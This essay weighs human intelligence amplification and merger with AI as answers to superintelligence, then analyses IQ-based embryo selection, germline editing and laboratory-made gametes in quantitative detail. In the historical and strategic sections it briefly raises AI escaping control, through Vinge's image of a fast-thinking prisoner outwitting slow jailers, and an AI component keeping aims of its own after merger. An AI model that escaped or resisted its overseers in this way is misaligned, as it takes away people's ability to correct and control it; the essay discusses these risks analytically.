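# Human cognitive enhancement and merger with AI as long-run futures

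## What it would mean for humans to keep pace with machines

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes people, living or yet to be born, better at solving problems that depend on thinking. Since the 1960s, writers on computing have usually discussed it alongside the prospect that machines will one day out-think people altogether. A mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks is usually called a superintelligence. If one is coming, people might try to keep some say in what happens next by becoming smarter themselves or merging with the machines.

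Humans might keep pace with machines by three main routes. The first is biological and changes the brain's own tissue, mostly through genes. Parents choose among embryos by predicted intelligence, or scientists edit an embryo's DNA. The second is brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain, write signals into it, or both. The third is close work with AI, in which a person and an AI system produce one answer or piece of work together, as a human-AI team. This requires neither genetics nor surgery. Implants or constant use might eventually lead to a merger, in which person and AI act as one agent. Whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does, is hard to classify as either human or machine.

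### IQ and its limits

Claims about amplification are usually stated in IQ points. An IQ test ranks people against a reference population, and testers convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15. About one person in 740 scores above 145, which is three SDs above the average.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the pseudonymous researcher tsvibt wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205, and estimates that about one person in a trillion would naturally reach that level. With some eight billion people alive, the expected number at that level is about 0.01, so nobody could have calibrated a test for it. The IQ figure is an extrapolation beyond any ability psychologists have observed. tsvibt grants that IQ is a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving but thinks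 it is good enough to select on.

Within the range that tests cover, the evidence supports that view fairly well. *SRG 4*, part of an online reading group's guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), cites research by Robertson and colleagues showing that even among students in the top 1% of quantitative ability, differences in cognitive performance predicted differences in later careers. The Flynn effect, a rise in average scores of about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, is harder to reconcile with it. Over seventy years that comes to 21 points, and it is hard to believe that people's grandparents were that much less intelligent. Some of the rise may reflect better nutrition or less lead, and some perhaps only familiarity with the kind of puzzle that tests contain. The guide also leaves open how IQ relates to philosophical ability or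 to skill at avoiding catastrophic errors, which are the abilities that matter most for handling a dangerous technology well.

Comparing people with machines is harder still, because a machine can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one. The writer Kevin Kelly concludes from this unevenness that "smarter than" has no clear meaning. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* responds that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but this has done them little good, and they survive because humans allow it. A rough overall ranking may be enough to judge who ends up in control.

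### From symbiosis to superintelligence

The idea of a thinking partnership with computers is older than the personal computer. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) modelled this partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other because the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. In 1957, Licklider, an American psychologist, had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and several more converting six experimenters' results into comparable units, after which he could compare them in seconds. He thought computers could take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

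Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" for the partnership between humans and computers. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. On that basis, he allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

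Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, treated a person and the person's aids as a single system. The aids were artifacts, language, methods of work, and the training needed to use the other three. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought that what people could achieve was unlikely to be "intelligence limited" and that better aids would let them do much more with the same brain. He proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, beginning with tools for computer programmers, and using those gains to achieve later ones. Each improvement would then help people make the next.

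Three years later the British statistician I. J. Good described a loop of improvement that didn't need humans. In extracts collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. A participant in the discussion under *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" and asked whether the argument still worked. The logic carries over, but each generation of improved people would take a couple of decades to grow up. Another participant pointed out that a wasp could far surpass all other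 wasps and still be unable to build a simple computer.

Good's forecast came with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This difficulty is now called alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought Good had missed the disturbing implication that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge used "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and old models of the future stop working, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through AI, computer networks together with their users, intimate interfaces between people and computers, or biology. He expected "intelligence amplification" to be much easier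 than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He reckoned that even in 1993 a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove safer, but he admitted that he could not show this. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" and would keep the rivalry that humans evolved over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign.

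Bostrom's *Superintelligence* organised these possibilities into five paths: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, BCIs, and better networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought genetic methods might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. He was much less optimistic about implants, because they carry serious health risks and compete with eyes and ears that already take in information very well. The brain is probably limited by something other than its inputs. One brain also couldn't simply download information from another, because each represents concepts in its own way.

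In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) summarised a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of a machine able to do most human jobs by 2050, and he urged a lot of uncertainty in both directions. By December 2026, AI systems have come a long way towards that. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, and regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. They have settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. At the leading AI companies they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research, so part of Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, is already running, though people still direct it. Techniques for aligning and monitoring these systems have not caught up. Any attempt to keep pace by making humans smarter would have to match systems that improve every few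 months.

### Three strategic claims

People who favour amplification or merger often conflate three claims about what it would achieve. The first is that enhanced people could keep up with AI, the second is that they could solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence, and the third is that merged people would have no separate AI to conflict with. Each claim depends on different facts, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

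Keeping pace with machines is the most demanding goal for human enhancement, because people's abilities would have to keep improving at the machines' rate and meet no lower ceiling. A single jump in ability, however large, would only delay the point at which machines overtake people, by roughly the size of the jump divided by the speed of AI progress. Bostrom rejects the idea that people could keep up. He argues that machine hardware can ultimately process far more information than any biological cortex, however enhanced, and that smarter humans would be overtaken sooner because they would make faster progress in computer science. Thinking speed is also a problem, and a few dozen extra IQ points would not obviously solve it. Vinge imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does, and has little doubt that the prisoner would escape.

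Solving alignment first requires one success before a deadline, and humans need not match machines afterwards. Bostrom sees the value of enhancement here. He would rather have "a more competent breed of human" oversee the transition to machine intelligence, even if the transition then came somewhat earlier. tsvibt goes further, believing that humans now alive cannot work out how to build advanced AI that leads to a good future, at least in the decades available. The seven-SD target comes from that belief.

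This claim holds only if alignment is blocked by a shortage of individual brilliance, rather than of time, experiments or cooperation between companies. tsvibt and Engelbart disagree on this. If Engelbart was right that raw intelligence is seldom the limit, people could solve alignment with the brains they already have, using better tools and better-organised research. tsvibt dismisses software aids as "weaksauce" and language models with a simple "no", arguing that nobody can see or understand the core of human thinking well enough to repair it from outside. Neither offers measurements, and tsvibt labels the summary table of methods "made-up numbers". Language models have improved enough that tsvibt's "no" needs a fuller defence.

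Enhanced people would also have to put more of their effort into safety than into building AI faster, and a high IQ doesn't guarantee that. They would have to arrive in time, too. A child born in 2028 from a selected or edited embryo turns 20 in 2048. tsvibt thinks there is probably time. Given what AI can do in 2026, that assumption looks like the weakest part of the case, which explains why some supporters want to halt AI development while the children grow up.

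Merging with AI is meant to end the competition between humans and machines by making them one agent, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has defended it along these lines. This works only if the pair has one set of aims and the human is the source of them. A fast connection does not ensure that. An AI component with aims of its own would still have them after someone wired it to a brain, so at least part of the alignment problem must be solved before merger. The human must also keep contributing something. Licklider warned of systems that began as attempts at full automation and kept their operators only for the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He refused to call these symbiotic, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A merged pair in which the machine does nearly all the thinking could drift into the same condition too gradually for anyone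 to notice when it happened.

Merger would also have to outcompete AI that works without people. If an AI runs faster or more cheaply without a person attached, somebody will have a reason to build that version, and merged people would then still face a separate AI. They would also face unmerged people, which was Vinge's worry about the elite.

### Algernon's law

All of this assumes that the human brain can be greatly improved. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, gives a general reason to doubt it: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Human brains grew enormously in the recent evolutionary past, so natural selection was plainly able to favour intelligence. If one simple mutation could still make people much smarter without a drawback, it would probably have spread by now. We should therefore expect a simple change that does make people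 much smarter to use more energy or to harm their health, sanity or other abilities. Yudkowsky compares the rule to Murphy's law, which is useful to engineers but has exceptions, and says that people can get around it, but only deliberately.

In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) turn the rule into a test by asking, for any proposed enhancement, why humans have not already evolved that way. The lack of a good answer is a warning that there is a hidden drawback, though a good answer does not prove that the enhancement is safe.

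Some enhancements would have had drawbacks in the past that matter less now. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. A brain that needed even more energy could be fatal to hunter-gatherers, who were often short of food, but it would have almost no downside for someone with plenty to eat. Similarly, the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean section has loosened that limit. The case for drugs that reduce the need for sleep is weaker, because sleep has important functions that scientists understand poorly, and nobody can say what the user would be giving up.

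In other cases natural selection could not produce an improvement, or has not had enough time to. No animal could have grown silicon chips. Bostrom and colleagues note that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, so many helpful variants may still be uncommon. New, mildly harmful mutations also keep appearing, and selection can remove them only at a limited rate. tsvibt concludes that people could apply much stronger selection than nature did, using variants that already exist.

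Human goals also differ from evolutionary ones. Selection favors leaving more surviving descendants, and contraception works directly against that, yet most users consider it a benefit. People might likewise accept some loss of fertility, or of the ability to track prey, in return for greater mathematical ability. Yudkowsky was willing to weaken some mental abilities to strengthen others, and suggested diverting neurons between them by electrically stimulating children's brains. The plan was wildly speculative as engineering, but it shows what people might have to give up in such a trade-off.

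Implants and AI tools pass the test easily because they use materials that evolution never had, although this doesn't resolve Bostrom's separate doubt about whether more input would help a brain that is short of capacity elsewhere. A pill that made any healthy adult brilliant should arouse suspicion, because the body could presumably have made the same chemical itself. Genetic selection passes reasonably well if it relies on many common variants of small effect that healthy people already carry. Even then, a variant that raises test scores may have other effects, which researchers would need to look for in large numbers of people.

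## Choosing embryos by predicted intelligence: Herasight and Nucleus

Embryo selection is the only genetic method of increasing intelligence that companies already sell. A couple going through fertility treatment often has several embryos and wants one child. The companies predict which embryo would grow into the most intelligent adult, but don't change its DNA. Two American firms, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics, publish figures for how many IQ points this adds. Nucleus's founder has advertised 14, Herasight has claimed 6 to 9, and a prominent critic put the maximum at about 6. Calculating all three figures with the same formula removes most of the disagreement.

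### From IVF to a ranked list

The procedure starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Hormone injections make a woman's ovaries ripen many eggs at once, a doctor collects them with a needle, and embryologists fertilise them in a dish. After five or six days, an embryologist takes a few cells from the outer layer of each surviving embryo, which would become the placenta, and freezes the embryo. A laboratory then copies and reads the DNA in the sample. The sample contains so little DNA that the reading has gaps and errors, but laboratories can repair many of them by comparing the reading with the parents' genomes.

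Clinics already used such biopsies to look for extra chromosomes and single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. A newer step gives each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen this way in 2021. Nucleus works from data that clinics have already collected. A couple sends in DNA data for up to 20 embryos, software reads more than seven million positions in each genome and scores the embryos on IQ and other traits, and the parents choose which one to implant (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*).

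### Building the score

The estimated effects come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS). Researchers recruit some hundreds of thousands of people who have given DNA and taken a cognitive test. At each of millions of positions where people's DNA commonly differs, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The researchers regress test scores on that number, one position at a time, while holding age, sex and broad ancestry constant. The slope is the variant's estimated effect, and for intelligence nearly all the slopes are tiny. To score an embryo, software multiplies each slope (b) by the number of copies the embryo carries (x) and adds up the results:

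score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

The slopes are only associations. The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* that neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a single causal variant also produces associations at the variants near it. Statistical methods can divide the effect among these neighbours so that the sum doesn't count it many times.

Family background is a harder problem, because parents pass on DNA and also bring up the child. Suppose a variant is more common among well-educated parents, whose homes are full of books. The GWAS will attribute some of the books' effect to the variant. This helps the score predict differences between strangers, but it doesn't help parents choose between two embryos who would grow up in the same house. A score for embryo selection therefore has to predict which of two siblings will do better.

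### The expected gain

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out the likely gain in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), and the pseudonymous writer Gwern extended their calculation in *Embryo selection*, adding costs and data from fertility patients. The calculation depends on how much predicted IQ varies among one couple's embryos and how far the best of them usually exceeds the average.

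Let R² be the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains across the population. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Predicted IQs vary less among one couple's embryos. If people pair up at random, half of the genetic variance comes from differences between couples' averages. The other half arises within families, because each embryo receives a random half of each parent's DNA. A couple can select only from that second half, so the predicted IQs of their embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2).

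The rest is a standard result about random draws. If i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then i(2) is 0.56 and i(10) is 1.54. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = 15 × i(n) × √(R²/2)

If a score explains 16% of the variance, the spread among the embryos is √0.08 × 15, or 4.24 points. Multiplying by 1.54 for ten embryos gives a gain of about 6.5 points. If R² were 0.33, roughly what all common variants together might explain, the spread would be 6.09 points and the gain about 9.4. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a spread of 7.5 points, equivalent to an R² of 0.5, and got a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos.

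| Embryos | i(n) | Gain at R² = 0.16 | Gain at R² = 0.33 | Gain at R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 24.3 |

Returns diminish quickly as the number of embryos or the predictor's R² increases. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, and doubling R² raises it by about 40%.

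The formula assumes that the effects of variants add up, that scores follow a normal distribution and that the laboratory reads each embryo's DNA correctly. These are reasonable approximations. It also assumes that parents pair up at random and that a variant's estimated effect is the same between siblings as between strangers, but neither assumption is quite true.

Its most generous assumption is that the top-ranked embryo becomes a baby, since many transferred embryos never do. If each transfer has an even chance of producing a birth, and the couple moves on to the next embryo on the list after a failure, the gain from ten embryos at an R² of 0.16 falls from 6.5 points to about 4.7. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev calls ten healthy embryos "quite optimistic", and many patients are in their late thirties or older and have far fewer.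 Gwern modelled the losses at every stage for two real groups of IVF patients, using the best score available in 2016, and found that a theoretical gain of about 3 points shrank to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Scores have improved a great deal since then, but patients don't have many more eggs to work with.

### Herasight's evidence

The most detailed public test of a score for this purpose is *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, which Herasight employees published in the journal *Intelligence and Cognitive Abilities* in April 2026. They built the score mainly from UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, 182,276 of whom had taken a 13-question test of verbal and numerical reasoning. They left siblings in the database out of the training data and tested the score on 4,642 pairs of them. They also tested it on 736 pairs of American siblings and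 fraternal twins, aged nine and ten, who had taken ten cognitive tests for the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study.

The team ran two regressions on each sample. The first ignored family membership. In the British sample, people one standard deviation higher on the polygenic score did 0.406 standard deviations better on the reasoning test, on average. Squaring 0.406 gives the share of variance explained, about 16%, which is the 0.16 used in the worked example. The second regression gave each family its own baseline, so it compared only siblings. The effect fell by about an eighth, to 0.355. In the American sample it barely fell, from 0.380 to 0.363. If the score mostly reflected home background, the effect would have fallen much more in the second regression.

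A 13-question test is a noisy measure of intelligence. The scores of people who took it twice correlated at only 0.61, and this noise makes any predictor look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the effect by the square root of that correlation, which raises 0.355 to 0.456. Combining both samples, the team got about 0.45. Putting 0.45 into the formula in place of √R² gives 7.3 points for ten embryos, and the uncorrected 0.355 gives 5.8. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight advertises a range of 6 to 9 points, which is optimistic given the company's own evidence, but not unreasonable.

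Gusev has dismissed the correction as a fudge factor. The correction seems right in principle, since parents presumably care about a child's ability rather than the child's score on one short test. The estimated gain also doesn't depend much on the exact figure for noise. The Herasight team also calculated its own figure from nearly 30,000 people who had taken the test twice, and using it changes the gain by about a quarter of a point.

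On raw test results, the estimates from Herasight and its critic Gusev differ by only a fraction of a point. Gusev simulated 100,000 families choosing from ten embryos, using a score that explained 14% of the variance. The 14% came from a large study of siblings by Howe and colleagues (2022), and Gusev treated it as the most that any GWAS-based score could explain. The simulated gain was 6 points, or about 3.5 with the best score of the time, which explained 4.9%. Squaring Herasight's uncorrected effect among siblings gives 12.6%, which is below Gusev's ceiling. If the tests behind the 14% were also noisy, correcting for noise would raise the ceiling too.

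Gusev was too pessimistic about how soon anyone would get near that ceiling. In the post, Gusev mocked the idea that a company's new algorithm would do much better than existing scores, but Herasight's score has since explained more than twice as much variance as the score Gusev described as current.

Other evidence is less favourable to Herasight. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* reports a study of 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins in Britain and 6,972 unrelated people. About half of the predictive power for intelligence and educational traits came from differences between families, which contributed less to predictions of height and body mass index. If half of a score's effect disappeared among siblings, the gain in the worked example would fall from 6.5 points to about 3.3. Herasight left data on years of schooling out of its score because they predict poorly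 within families, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. But a buyer cannot assume that one company's result holds for another company's score.

Outsiders can't check the headline accuracy figure of 16.4% either, because Herasight has withheld its scoring weights and important parts of its method, saying they underlie a commercial product. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for the full algorithm. Two eventually dropped the request, but the third recommended rejecting the paper unless the company disclosed the algorithm. The editor published the paper with a note that nobody could independently verify the variance figures. Every author works for Herasight and owns shares in it. The team did build a second score from public data, which also kept most of its effect among siblings, so other researchers can check the general finding about families.

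The score also works less well for people of non-European ancestry, because nearly all the training data came from people of European ancestry. In the American sample, it kept 66% of its effect in African Americans, 59% in East Asian Americans and 89% in Hispanic Americans, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 children. If the same loss applies between siblings, the expected gain shrinks in proportion, so an African American couple with ten embryos would expect to gain about 4.8 points, compared with 7.3 for a white couple.

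### Nucleus's 14 points

Nucleus sells predictions of intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. In September 2026 it introduced a set of models called Vitruvian. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports that the founder, Kian Sadeghi, said the intelligence model could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points.

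Nucleus's advertised 14 points are the expected gap between the embryos with the highest and lowest predicted IQ. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, citing the company's technical document, gives this gap as 14.3 points among ten embryos and 10.8 among five. The document puts the top embryo's advantage over an average one at about 7.2 points, half the advertised figure.

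The formula supports this. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the worst of ten embryos is as far below the average as the best is above it, and the gap between them is twice the gain. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings and says it explains 19% of the variance. With an R² of 0.19, the formula gives a gap of 14.2 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, which matches the company's numbers almost exactly.

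Gusev had already objected to this kind of comparison because couples without the test don't set out to implant the embryo with the lowest score. They pick one at random, or the one that looks healthiest. The right figure for ten embryos is therefore 7.2. If Nucleus's 19% includes a correction for noisy tests, the company is claiming almost exactly what Herasight's study implies.

Smaller figures in the press mostly come from different assumptions. Komando cites an outside analysis that put the gain near 5 points. Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, a company profile that reprints news coverage, traces this figure to choosing among five embryos, where half of 10.8 is 5.4. The same coverage mentions older peer-reviewed modelling that gave 2.5 points for the best of five. The formula gives 2.5 points when a score explains about 4% of the variance, as scores did a few years ago.

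InfoVaticana also reports a different objection from the computational biologist Lior Pachter, that the 10.8-point figure assumes couples pair up at random, which they do not do for cognitive traits. Pachter is right that this inflates the figure. When people with similar genes for a trait have children together, less of the population's variance lies within families, so there is less to select from. But the effect is probably modest. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, for example, the gain would fall by about a tenth, from 7.2 points to 6.4.

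On 11 September the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several advertising claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the regulator found the company had overstated how accurately it could predict IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk. The regulator also found that the evidence did not show Nucleus could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

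The regulator's finding is compatible with a real average gain. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so siblings differ a lot, and even a score as good as Herasight's corrected figure accounts for only about a fifth of the variance among them. A couple who used such a score to choose between two embryos would still get the less intelligent one about 35% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random.

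### Effects on other traits

Choosing embryos for intelligence can shift other traits. Gusev cites research in which genetic variants that raise IQ also tended to raise the risk of autism (genetic correlation 0.21) and lower conscientiousness (−0.25). Selecting for years of schooling could make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely. If 1% of children would otherwise develop the disorder, that would mean about four more cases per thousand.

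Herasight replies that it looked for such side effects and mostly found benefits. Its team compared the company's score with 20 psychological traits in American children. Children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and fewer psychosis-like experiences, and they showed no increase in autistic traits. These results are reassuring about childhood, but the children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia to have appeared. The team also compared children from different families, so home background could account for some of the benefit.

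Among adult siblings in UK Biobank, those with higher scores tended to have slightly less heart and metabolic disease, though only the result for high blood pressure was statistically clear. The team found no link to Alzheimer's disease, but there were just 461 cases, and most participants had not reached the age when dementia usually begins.

Some findings in this area are hard to explain. Young and colleagues (2022) separated a variant's effect on the person who carries it from its association with the ability of that person's children when they do not inherit it. For cognitive ability, the two had a correlation of −0.59, as though variants that help a child did harm when a parent carried them. Gusev does not believe the reversal is real and suspects a hidden distortion in the data. If he is right, the same distortion probably affects the scores.

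Gusev also doubts that selecting for IQ would improve other parts of a child's life, and cites genetic research that found no effect of intelligence on mortality or cancer. Herasight's comparisons of siblings suggest modest effects on education and family income, and no detectable difference in happiness. The highest-scoring of ten embryos would be about 1.1 standard deviations above the family's average score, which the team estimates corresponds to 0.17 standard deviations more education and 0.11 standard deviations more family income.

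### No grown children to check

Nobody has yet compared the adult IQs of people selected as embryos with those of people who were not. The first baby selected with a polygenic score is about five years old, and the company that scored the embryo was offering predictions of disease. All the IQ figures come from adults and children who were not selected as embryos. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening because there isn't enough evidence that it is safe and effective, Radar Digital reports.

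Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* presents the sibling tests as evidence that the technology is ready. These tests are a good substitute for a trial because chance determines which variants each sibling inherits from each parent. But they can't show whether the biopsy and the patchy DNA reading reduce accuracy, or whether parents treat a child differently after paying for a high score. A proper trial would assign some couples the top-ranked embryo and others a random one. About 70 children in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 7 IQ points. However, couples would have to accept the random choice, and researchers would have to wait years to test the children's IQ reliably and decades to see how their careers turned out.

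Even if the 7 points are real, they would do little to help people keep up with machines. In a group of children with an average IQ of 107 instead of 100, about one in 180 would score above 145, roughly four times the usual share. According to Komando, about 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If all of their parents had ten embryos and chose the one with the highest score, the number of people above 145 in that generation would rise by about 6%. tsvibt's target of 105 points above average is about fifteen times what one round of selection can produce. Shulman and Bostrom also recognized this limit and looked for larger gains from repeating selection over several generations of embryos in the laboratory.

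## Editing embryos and making eggs and sperm in the laboratory

Embryo selection can only pick the best of the embryos a couple has, and most couples have few. A typical round of IVF yields about five, according to *Superbabies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation. By the formula for expected gain, a couple using Herasight's score would still need about 3,000 embryos to gain 15 IQ points.

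The best of ten embryos is typically only 1.1 standard deviations above the family's average on the polygenic score. To go much further, a laboratory would have to choose what goes into the genome rather than rely on chance. It could edit many variants, breed several generations of cells in a dish, or pick whole chromosomes.

### Three ways to build a genome

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Scientists put an editing protein into the cell along with a short guide RNA that steers the protein to a matching stretch of DNA. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known editor, cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to rejoin them. Base editors cut only one strand. As *A hit for base editing* explains, an enzyme alters a single letter so that the cell reads an A as a G, or a C as a T. A nick in the opposite strand then prompts the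 cell to rewrite that strand to match.

A large gain in intelligence would require hundreds of edits. Visscher and colleagues note that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which is 0.15 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 50 points takes more than 330 edits. Nobody can make that many in one embryo, so *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of the field, considers editing cells in repeated rounds. After each round, technicians would read the DNA of the surviving cells, choose one with the right changes and no damage, and grow more cells from it for the next round. The final cell would then have to become an egg, a sperm or an embryo.

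The second method depends on in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells. IVG could give a couple a thousand embryos, but one round of selection among them would add only about 14 IQ points with a score like Herasight's. Shulman and Bostrom saw more promise in repeated selection. A laboratory would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each round would produce a new generation without anyone being born. Assuming a score that captured half the variance in IQ, they estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points.

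tsvibt, whose real name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, favours a shortcut that leaves out the embryos. Stem cells would go through meiosis, the division that shuffles each pair of chromosomes and passes on one of each. Technicians would read the DNA of the resulting cells, fuse the best two, and start again. tsvibt reckons that this could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000. First, though, somebody has to find out how to make human cells go through meiosis in a dish and keep growing afterwards.

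Chromosome selection works with larger pieces. Each parent has two copies of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, so a child's genome has 46 places to fill. Suppose a laboratory could score both of a parent's copies and always use the better one. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and each chromosome accounts for about 1/46 of the variance in the score. The total gain is therefore

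0.56 × √46 ≈ 3.8 standard deviations

This is more than three times the gain from ten embryos. With ten unrelated donors, the laboratory could choose the best two of 20 copies of each chromosome and gain about 11 standard deviations, but the child could have up to ten genetic parents.

The arithmetic of chromosome selection is easier than physically handling the chromosomes. Chromosomes are tiny, sorting machines would probably break them, and sperm pack their DNA so tightly that it is hard to reach. Researchers have made some progress with other cells. Petris, Grazioli and van Bijsterveldt (2025), in *High-Fidelity Human Chromosome Transfer and Elimination*, moved a human chromosome into specialised cells where they could alter it, then used it to replace its counterpart in other human cells with little genetic damage. tsvibt (2022), in *Chromosome selection*, suggests a method that avoids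 handling chromosomes. A cell with a double set of 92 chromosomes would shed half of them at random, and technicians would keep the daughter cells with the best remaining set. However, these cells would have 46 chromosomes, twice as many as an egg or sperm.

### The 50-point estimate

tsvibt uses a short calculation to show how much such methods could achieve. If a genome is s standard deviations above average on a score that explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, the expected gain is

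gain = 15 × √R² × s

The score tsvibt cites explains a little over 12% of the variance. This is roughly one-ninth, and the square root of one-ninth is one-third. Ten standard deviations on the score therefore correspond to 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points.

That is less than half of tsvibt's target of 105 points, but the children would vary, and a few would reach it. Eight-ninths of the variance in IQ would still come from other genes and from upbringing, so children with an average of 150 would have a standard deviation of about 14. Roughly one in 20,000 would reach 205, compared with one in a trillion people today. A country that raised a million of these children could expect about 50 of them to be as able as tsvibt thinks the problem of AI requires.

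The 12% is reasonable, since Herasight's score predicted differences between siblings about as well. But if half the score's effect came from family background, as the British twin study found for other scores, the 50 points would fall to 25.

The assumption that effects keep adding up is much harder to defend. Herasight tested its score on roughly 9,300 British siblings, and the highest scorer was probably about 3.8 standard deviations above average. The highest scorer among all eight billion people alive is probably about 6.4 above. Nobody has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average, so no study can show what such a genome does.

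Visscher and colleagues give the assumption some support, writing that human genetics and selection experiments on animals and plants show mostly additive effects. Breeders have also taken animals far outside their original range. Modern meat chickens weigh about four times as much at eight weeks as a typical breed from 1957. But these chickens suffer from weak legs and heart failure, and breeders produced them over dozens of generations, discarding the animals that failed. A laboratory that went straight to ten standard deviations would skip those checks. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not survive, and that variants harmless in ordinary genomes might interact badly in combinations too rare for anyone to have observed. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* recommends trying large jumps in animals first, which would at least show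 whether such jumps produce healthy offspring.

Side effects would grow too. Ten standard deviations is about nine times the shift that a couple gets from ten embryos, so the weak link between IQ-raising variants and autism, for example, might matter much more. One answer in the *Methods* survey is that strong methods are powerful enough for parents to accept a smaller gain in IQ and hold other risks steady. But this only works for risks that geneticists have already measured.

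Editing also requires knowing which variants cause the difference, since many in a polygenic score merely sit near a causal one. This matters little when a laboratory selects whole chromosomes or embryos, because neighbouring variants are inherited together. But editing a non-causal neighbour instead of the causal variant has either no effect or an unexpected one. For a trait such as IQ, the loss is proportional, so if half the edited variants are not causal, half the gain disappears. Visscher and colleagues say that geneticists know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty. The 50-point estimate therefore suits repeated selection much better than editing.

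### The marks that a laboratory cell lacks

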